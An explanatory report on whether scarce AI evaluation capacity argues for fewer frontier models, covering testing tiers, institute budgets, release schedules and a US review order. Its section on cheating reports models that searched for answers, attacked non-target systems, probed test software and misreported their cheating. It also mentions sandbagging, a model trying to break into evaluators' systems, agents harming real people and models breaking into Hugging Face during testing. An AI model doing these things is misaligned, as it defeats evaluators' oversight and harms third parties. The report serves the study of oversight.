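# Evaluation and audit capacity as an argument for fewer frontier AI models

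## The argument in outline, and the terms it needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Before a company releases one, government institutes and independent organisations sometimes test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They can test only a limited number each year, and new models come out quickly, so one argument is that oversight would work better if there were fewer models.

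A handful of bodies do much of the outside testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until autumn 2026. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in testing models for deceptive behaviour.

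The argument for fewer models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluation can find serious faults in a model, such as an ability to help someone build a biological weapon, or safeguards that a user can easily get around.
2. Evaluation capacity is limited. There is only so much staff time, computing power, access and expertise to spend on testing in any given period.
3. More models therefore mean less depth, that is, less testing effort for each model, or else more models that no outsider tests at all.
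4. So a smaller number of models would be better overseen.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an early version of this argument at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, when a senator asked him whether it was dangerous for so few companies to build the most capable systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he answered that it had dangers but also a benefit: "the fewer of us that you really have to keep a careful eye on". He added that there had to be enough providers for consumers to have a choice. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, was more alarmed that a few companies could shape what people believe, and spoke of technocracy combined with oligarchy.

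The premise that evaluation finds serious faults is probably true in the modest sense that it finds some. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to tests by the British and American institutes that found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that current methods give unreliable results both for what models can do and for how they tend to behave, and that some harms surface only after release. Models in experiments have also performed worse under test than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of roughly its first year of work, described the science as too young for any test to certify a model as safe. How many faults evaluation catches matters for the rest of the argument, since the less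 a test would have found, the less is lost when a model goes without one.

Evaluation capacity is fixed in the short term but can change over time, because governments set their institutes' budgets and developers mostly decide how much access outsiders get. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still outmaneuver them if they lacked money and scientific expertise. Someone who accepts his point might well conclude that governments should give the agencies more resources rather than limit the number of models.

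If evaluation capacity is fixed, the average depth of evaluation falls as the number of models grows. The riskiest models need not get less scrutiny, however, because how evaluators divide their time is a policy choice. They can give one model two months and another an afternoon, or draw on what they learned from a close predecessor. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a similar concern. They fear that a rule covering too many models would draw regulators away from the most concerning risks, especially because government has little technical expertise to spare. They propose aiming the rules at large developers, which doesn't require reducing the number of models.

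Finally, the conclusion is only about oversight. Even if fewer models would be better overseen, deciding that there should be fewer also requires a judgement about the downsides of a reduction. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is one attempt at that judgement for the extreme case, a merger of all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence. Its tentative guess is that the merger would do harm by concentrating power.

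### Frontier models, open weights and derivatives

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer (the organisation that trains the model) produces these numbers by running a training process over huge quantities of text and other data. A *frontier* model is defined by how it compares with other models. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best available. Under this definition, a model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones appear.

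The definition of a frontier model affects how many models are waiting to be tested. AISI began with a narrower group, the systems likely to match or surpass the current best, and used training compute as a rough guide to identify them. Its staff admitted that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk. The shortage of evaluators looks worse under a broad definition than under a narrow one, even when the numbers of evaluators and released models are the same.

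The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it and alter it. The most common alteration is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. People also merge models and compress them to run on cheaper hardware. Each result is a derivative, and the model it came from is its base model. Fine-tuning can add a skill that the base model lacked or remove the safeguards that an evaluator tested, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Brundage and colleagues largely exclude open-weight models from their proposals for this sort of reason, because access and safeguards raise different questions when everybody has the file. But open-weight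 models are not far behind closed ones. On cyber tasks, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Both are frontier models by the one-year measure, at least on this kind of task.

### What happens in an evaluation

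A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous capabilities, safeguards or behaviour before its release. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide evaluators' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access ranges from sending prompts and reading replies, with little other information about the model, to inspecting its internal workings with comprehensive information about it. Evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. More access can reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability the model has. But it can also strain evaluation capacity further, so a push for better evaluations may worsen the shortage.

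AISI asks for both the version of each model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Its evaluators can't measure what a model knows about pathogens if the model refuses to discuss them. They also want to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model themselves.

Evaluators have to design their tests earlier, because the weeks before a release leave no time for it. They start from a specific pathway to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if such a person wrote them, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with inexperienced people. Evaluators also need a baseline, such as the scores of human experts or of existing models, or the result will mean little. AISI writes and reviews its methods, and even drafts the report, before it receives the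 model. Much of this work applies to more than one model, so part of the work of evaluation doesn't grow with the number of models, although tests become less useful as models improve and begin to score near the top.

Then the evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, a step they call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, fine-tune the model on related tasks, and build software around it that lets it use tools or try again after a failure. They will underestimate the model's ability if they put in too little effort, and overestimate it if they tune the model on the tasks they will later score, so AISI uses separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. Its staff conceded that they were a long way from claiming to draw out as much ability as a determined attacker might.

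The tests themselves range from cheap to very expensive. Automated question sets are at the cheap end. In agent tests the model has to act, for example by breaking into a target computer system to find a hidden "flag". Experts may spend days probing the model by hand, which is known as red-teaming, and in uplift studies researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and without it. AISI sorted these into tiers:

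| Tier | What evaluators do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests, one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. An institute's throughput, the number of models it can test in a given period, therefore depends heavily on how often the light tier is enough. When AISI described the scheme, it was an open scientific question whether the light tier reliably catches what the heavier ones would. Developers also use lighter tests where they can when they test their own models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes benchmark comparisons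 that take days and are often sufficient for models below the frontier or for small improvements. The most realistic exercises simulate large parts of an attack from end to end and are so demanding that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

Scores alone can mislead, so evaluators also read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did during a test. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because it holds back on purpose. It may also pass by cheating. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading transcripts takes time, and there can be too much material for people to read. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an investigation involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The investigators could not query the model in question,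 and they had so much material that they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In the last step, AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release, early enough for the developer to strengthen a safeguard. According to the Forum, designated people at the company, separate from those who ran its own tests, then typically make the release decision and formally accept any remaining risk.

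### How an audit differs

If a developer's flagship chatbot does well on all these tests, that is good evidence about the chatbot but no evidence about whether a thief could copy the weights from the company's servers, or whether staff are using a stronger, unreleased model under looser controls. Those are questions for an audit, which is independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims and practices by people who can see non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models. They warn in particular about "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and take it to represent the whole company.

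Audits can take far longer than evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The second takes at least months and draws on internal documents and interviews across several departments, and the third takes several years. At the fourth, auditors would verify continuously and be able to detect deliberate deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues considered not yet technically possible. As of December 2025, they thought that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist, though they counted METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic among the first examples of the lowest level. The law has since begun to create demand for audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party for an independent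 audit every year. The number of audits required by such a rule depends on the number of large developers. The number of models affects it only indirectly, through the amount of material inside each company.

### Developers, models and versions

The number of developers, the number of models and the number of deployed versions are easy to confuse, and confusing them makes the argument look stronger than it is. There are few developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. There are more models, because one developer may release many. In September 2024, for instance, OpenAI released o1 together with o1-mini, a much smaller model that could still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Besides their public releases, developers also have research models, previews for partners and models fine-tuned for particular customers.

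A deployed version is a model plus the configuration in which people use it, including its standing instructions, its filters, its tools, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. The developer can change any of these without changing the weights. Brundage and colleagues observe that even a modest change, such as a new tool or a relaxed filter, can materially alter the potential for misuse, and that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

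These numbers can change independently. If two developers merge and keep both product lines, there is one fewer company to audit but the same number of models to test. If a developer withdraws four small models and offers the fifth in a dozen configurations, the number of models falls but the number of versions may rise. Altman's remark about "us" referred to developers, but the premise about depth concerns models, and an attacker obtains a deployed version or, with open weights, the file itself. An argument for testing fewer models therefore doesn't by itself support having fewer companies, and a market with only two developers could still produce more models than AISI and CAISI could test.

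## How much testing government institutes and outside evaluators can do

UK AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or about 15 a year, but it didn't test all of them before release. It began its evaluations in November 2023, while its results cover models released from 2022 onwards, and it also tests some open-source models. Its total doesn't separate tests before release from tests after it. The total is also getting old. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director, gave it in *Our 2025 year in review* in December 2025, and DSIT (2026), the government department that AISI belongs to, repeated it the following July. AISI may well have tested more models since, but the total doesn't show its recent pace.

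### Budgets and staff

UK AISI has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Besides pre-deployment evaluation, the money pays for research on making models safer, advice to governments, and grants to outside researchers. DSIT has set aside £240 million for AISI over the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the institute will get another £120 million. That would raise the average by half if the government spreads it over the same four years.

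More funding doesn't automatically get AISI more evaluators, because it competes for them with the companies it tests. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government at below private-sector salaries. They also call these people AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of CAISSI's parent institute has also served as its acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)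 described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, and by November the staff had been told to report informally to an office there. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

Now that CAISI has stopped publishing, it is hard for outsiders to tell how many models it tests. The halt may also make other evaluators' work harder. When CAISI was still publishing, it built a tool to search its old test records for cheating and shared what it found, including models that had looked up the answers to cyber exercises online. Other evaluators could use those examples to fix their own tests.

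### What limits a single evaluation

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. A few days is enough for the automated tests in AISI's light tier, but not for the checks and reporting that follow, let alone expert red-teaming.

Limited access to the model can restrict testing as much as a lack of time. Evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer caps the traffic on it. They soon reach the cap and can't run large tests in the time they have.

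Those caps matter more as tests grow. An AI agent reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments of words, and it uses more of them the longer it works. Evaluators usually stop it after a set number. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when researchers raised that number. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. With fewer than 30 million, no model could finish one simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, the estimate rose to 14 hours. An evaluator who can afford only the smaller budget could therefore badly underestimate what an attacker with more money could do with the model.

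AISI usually runs each task ten times per model, which multiplies the number of tokens needed. For a set of 78 cyber tasks, the number in one part of that study, ten runs of each would use at most about 2 billion tokens under the lower cap and 39 billion under the higher one. If the developer's connection carried a million tokens a minute (a figure invented for illustration), the runs would take up to a day and a half under the lower cap and up to 27 days under the higher one. Two evaluators sharing the connection equally would each need twice as long.

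Not every test gets more expensive in this way. AISI found that tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference on a set of health questions. Tokens are also getting cheaper, and AISI's researchers are trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

Harder tests cost money to build as well as to run. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity test, one that would require models to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10 to 20% of CAISI's annual budget. The evaluator could test several models with the same flaws until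 someone fixed or published them.

### Why each model takes more work

The staff time needed to test each model is probably rising too, partly because developers have improved their safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get around the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its staff still found weaknesses in every system they tested, but a red team now has to spend much longer on a well-protected model before it can report anything useful.

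Test writers also have to keep replacing tests that become too easy for models. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, even with the small token budget.

Then there is cheating, which forces evaluators to check results that they could once have taken at face value. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, cheating means breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The tests were cyber exercises of the hidden-flag kind. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every one of them tried to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each:

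| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

That is between 37 and 67 suspect runs per model. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software in case it leaked the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI suspects the details of training matter more.

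AISI found the attempts by having a language model read the full record of each run. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. It can still miss cases, so the percentages are minimums. Two easier methods worked badly. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

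AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, its automated safety tests produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and one case study covered 6,390. At ten minutes each, a team of five would need more than five weeks to read them all. The monitor can narrow down what people have to read, but someone still has to check the monitor.

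Undetected cheating would usually make a model look more capable than it is. Overestimating capability is the less dangerous error in a safety test, but a developer has little reason to delay a release over a score that the model got by looking up the answer. AISI says the extra checking slows down its results and, in the worst case, can invalidate them. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

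Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. In one exercise, which had no honest solution because AISI had misconfigured it, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. In a more serious incident, which AISI reported in August 2026, agents given internet access for a cyber test used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and that several of its teams worked on security until it could resume most testing around the start of October. AISI now monitors evaluations while they run, which adds work that hardly existed when models could only answer questions.

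### A rough estimate of throughput

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many models AISI can test in a year. Suppose 30 to 50 of its technical staff work on testing, in teams of five, for 44 weeks a year. They spend half their time building tests and improving methods and security, and the other half testing particular models. Each evaluation needs one team for each of four areas, such as cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and safeguards.

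The time per model comes from AISI's tiers. If the light tier takes each team a week and a half, it uses six team-weeks per model. A full evaluation, which goes through the light, standard and elevated tiers, takes each team about seven weeks if the elevated tier's "several weeks" means four, for a total of 28 team-weeks.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Teams of five | 6 | 10 |
| Team-weeks a year | 264 | 440 |
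| Team-weeks for testing particular models | 132 | 220 |
| Models a year, light tier only | 22 | 37 |
| Models a year, all three tiers | 5 | 8 |

AISI has tested about 15 systems a year, which falls between the figures in the last two rows, as expected if it tests most models lightly and a few in depth. At the middle of the range, its teams could put about four models a year through every tier and another eleven through the light tier only.

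The staffing numbers, the division of time and the four areas are all guesses. AISI's published totals don't include how many people work on each model or how many models reach each tier, and either number could change the result substantially. For example, if 80 people tested models, the teams could fully evaluate about 13 a year. If every transcript needed a human reader, the figure would fall well below five.

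The estimate for CAISSI is even rougher. If it tested as many models for the same money as AISI, one-eighth of AISI's budget would let it examine about one model a year in depth, or three to five lightly. That may be too low, because AISI's budget also pays for grants and research that CAISSI may not have to fund. These estimates also leave out the capacity of METR, Apollo Research and the EU AI Office. But adding up each organisation's total would count some models twice, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which both AISI and METR tested.

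### Too few staff, or too little access

Fewer models would directly relieve a staff shortage. If a developer decides not to make a model that would have needed a full evaluation, AISI has 28 team-weeks to spend on something else. It also saves the computing costs of that evaluation.

A shortage of access is different, because developers, and sometimes governments, decide who may test a model and for how long. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, they write, the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Until then, it had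 evaluators available but no new American models for them to test, and that would have been true whether the companies were about to release two models or twenty.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He blamed this dependence for the short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks. He is probably right about the windows and connections, which a developer could improve immediately. The expense of the benchmarks is harder to explain that way, because a zero-day vulnerability would cost just as much if the law forced companies to give evaluators access.

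Fewer models could make access worse in one respect. If the same evaluators had half as many models to test, about twice as many would share each connection, and each would get less access unless developers raised the limits. A developer with fewer releases might give evaluators longer to test each one, but it might also hurry, especially if a competitor was about to release something better.

Some of the testing evaluators want to do doesn't depend on releases. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or while the developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. To catch such behaviour early, outside evaluators would need access to unreleased models. A developer could release fewer models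 without training or testing any fewer.

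## How fast frontier models are released, and what a 30-day review can cover

OpenAI brought out eight new versions of its main GPT series in the year to November 2026:

| Version | First general release | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3 | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
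| GPT-6 | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 | 29 September 2026 | 26 |
| GPT-6.2 | 18 November 2026 | 50 |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's developer *Changelog* (2026). The date for GPT-5.3, which first appeared as a coding model, is from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and the date for GPT-6.2 is from an aggregator, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The median interval between releases was 50 days. Three of the eight intervals were shorter than 30 days, so if a government had tested each version for the 30 days before its release, its reviews of OpenAI alone would have overlapped three times, by two to four days.

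OpenAI's log can't show how fast other companies release models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had already released Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and the Chinese open-weight series Kimi had reached K2.7. Those version numbers suggest frequent updates, but the time between releases can't be calculated without dates. Any total for the whole industry therefore depends on an assumption about how OpenAI's rivals compare with it.

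### What counts as a new model

Eight is a low count, because it treats everything OpenAI sells under one version number as a single model. Wider definitions give much higher counts for the same period:

| What counts as a new model | OpenAI's total |
|---|---|
| New version numbers only | 8 |
| Each size and coding version separately | 17 |
| Also the fast "Instant" and slow "Pro" versions | 22 |
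| Also restricted models for cybersecurity and biology | 26 |
| Also updates to the chat model in ChatGPT | 32 |

None of these totals includes OpenAI's image, video and speech models.

The smaller sizes are often close to the frontier, so evaluators can't ignore them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, the company's flagship of two months before. All three sizes of GPT-5.6 also got much better at exploiting software flaws when they had more time to reason. The Pro versions are easier to leave out. They use more computing power on each answer, and at least one earlier Pro version, o3-pro, had the same underlying model as the ordinary o3.

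Most updates to the chat model look trivial for safety. One in March 2026 mainly reduced teasing phrases at the end of replies. But in September OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. The fix made the models better at operating a computer, and OpenAI advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had flagged more of the model's content. OpenAI also changes how long a model thinks by default, and did so three times for GPT-5.2 in January and February 2026 without releasing a new model.

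Safeguards complicate the count further. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 has fewer, for selected partners who do defensive security work. An evaluator needs to test the model only once to learn what it can do, but has to test both products to learn what an attacker can get out of it, and test again whenever Anthropic changes a filter. The count of 32 also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because they don't appear in a public changelog.

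### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary review with these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
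2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
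5. The developer then releases the model to the public. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and public release.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify. The 30-day period was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

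An official announced in early August that the framework was final, but CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it as of 10 September. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI because it depends on American companies for most of the frontier models it tests before release.

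The benchmark and the threshold are secret too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It also objects that there are no established criteria for choosing trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big companies had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

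The NSA may want access to more than the covered models, since a top official said in August that it wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. Testing a model takes much more work than having access to it, but if the NSA meant to test every model it had access to, its workload would depend on the last row of the table of counts rather than the first.

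### What fits into 30 days

A 30-day review allows serious testing but not full expert red-teaming, the deepest kind, which normally takes several weeks. The light and standard tiers of testing together take about three weeks by UK AISI's published timings, leaving about nine days for red-teaming. Long agent tests alone could take up most of the 30 days if the developer tightly limits traffic to the model.

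The developer also needs time to fix what the evaluators find. If a repair takes two weeks and the evaluators find a fault on day 20, the developer will have to either postpone a release planned for day 30 or release the model with the fault.

The average number of reviews under way at once is the number of releases a year multiplied by the length of a review as a fraction of a year. For OpenAI's eight versions, that is 8 × 30/365, or about 0.7. The table extends the calculation to the three leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), and then to five by adding the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. It assumes that every release gets the full 30 days and that the other developers release as often as OpenAI, though they may release more or less often.

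| What counts as a new model | OpenAI alone | Three developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers (8 a year each) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Sizes and coding versions (17) | 1.4 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| All named models, including restricted ones (26) | 2.1 | 6.4 | 10.7 |

The five-developer column is mostly hypothetical for an American review, since Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer their models to the NSA.

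Averages understate the busiest weeks because releases come in clusters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. If each model had been under review for the 30 days before its release, the government would have had four OpenAI models to test at once from 30 August to 3 September, almost three times the average when each size is counted separately.

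These workloads may be manageable. Suppose one team of five reviews each model for cyber capabilities only, and teams spend half their time building tests, as in the estimate for AISI. Reviewing every new version from three developers would then take four teams, or 20 people. Reviewing every size and coding version would take about 42 people, and reviewing every named model about 64, with more needed at peak times. These staffing assumptions are guesses, but the ratios between the totals don't depend on them. Reviewing every named model takes about three times as many people as reviewing every new version, the same increase as going from one developer to three. A government short of evaluators could therefore save a lot of work by reviewing each family of models together, without developers making fewer models.

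### The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after the order and well before the framework existed. Outsiders had already tested both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests.

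On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

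Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. It tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, though it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose in the dispute, and the government has not published a comparable one.

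Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 came back for ordinary users on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve" it, according to GovConWire.

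A month of review before release might not have prevented this, since thousands of hours of testing had not. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, an agreed standard for rating how serious a jailbreak is would have helped more than extra testing time. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access customer by customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the request to conversations with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology, which were worried about how such a capable model could be misused. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI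 to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and released all three sizes generally on 9 July, 13 days later. It objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying that it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. But it accepted the process while the government worked out a repeatable procedure. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had little choice after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and that the review is voluntary in name only.

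Another complaint was that the government had not prepared. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, as telling Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". He called the result an opaque system that ran almost on "vibes" and claimed that the government had imposed an almost complete moratorium on new releases. Any such moratorium was short. OpenAI's 76-day gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 was the longest of the year, but opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June would have shortened it by only 13 days, to 63, which is still longer than any of the four gaps before it.

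### Whether a shortage of reviewers delayed anything

There is no direct evidence that a shortage of reviewers held up either company's models. Anthropic's models were offline because of a specific report about their safeguards, and OpenAI presented its delay as a stopgap while officials designed a procedure. Neither company blamed a queue or a lack of staff. Khan's criticism comes closest to such evidence, and experienced reviewers would plausibly have dealt with the Amazon report in less than 18 days. But he was criticising how the government made its decisions, and he didn't identify a model that had to wait for a reviewer.

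The two cases overlapped from 24 to 30 June, when the government was dealing with both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Officials may have moved more slowly on one because of the other, though no public account describes this. By September the visible delay was shorter. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations first and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The government may have tested Astra for weeks before the limited release, or hardly at all. As long as it keeps the framework secret and publishes no review dates, a queue could form without outsiders knowing.

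## Why scarce testing might favour fewer models: a worked calculation

Suppose two teams spend 50 weeks a year testing models, which gives them 100 team-weeks. At three team-weeks per model, they can test about 33 models a year. If developers release 40, the backlog grows by about seven models a year. After three years, 20 models are waiting, and the teams would need about seven months to clear them even if nobody released anything new. These numbers are illustrative, as are the values in the calculations below.

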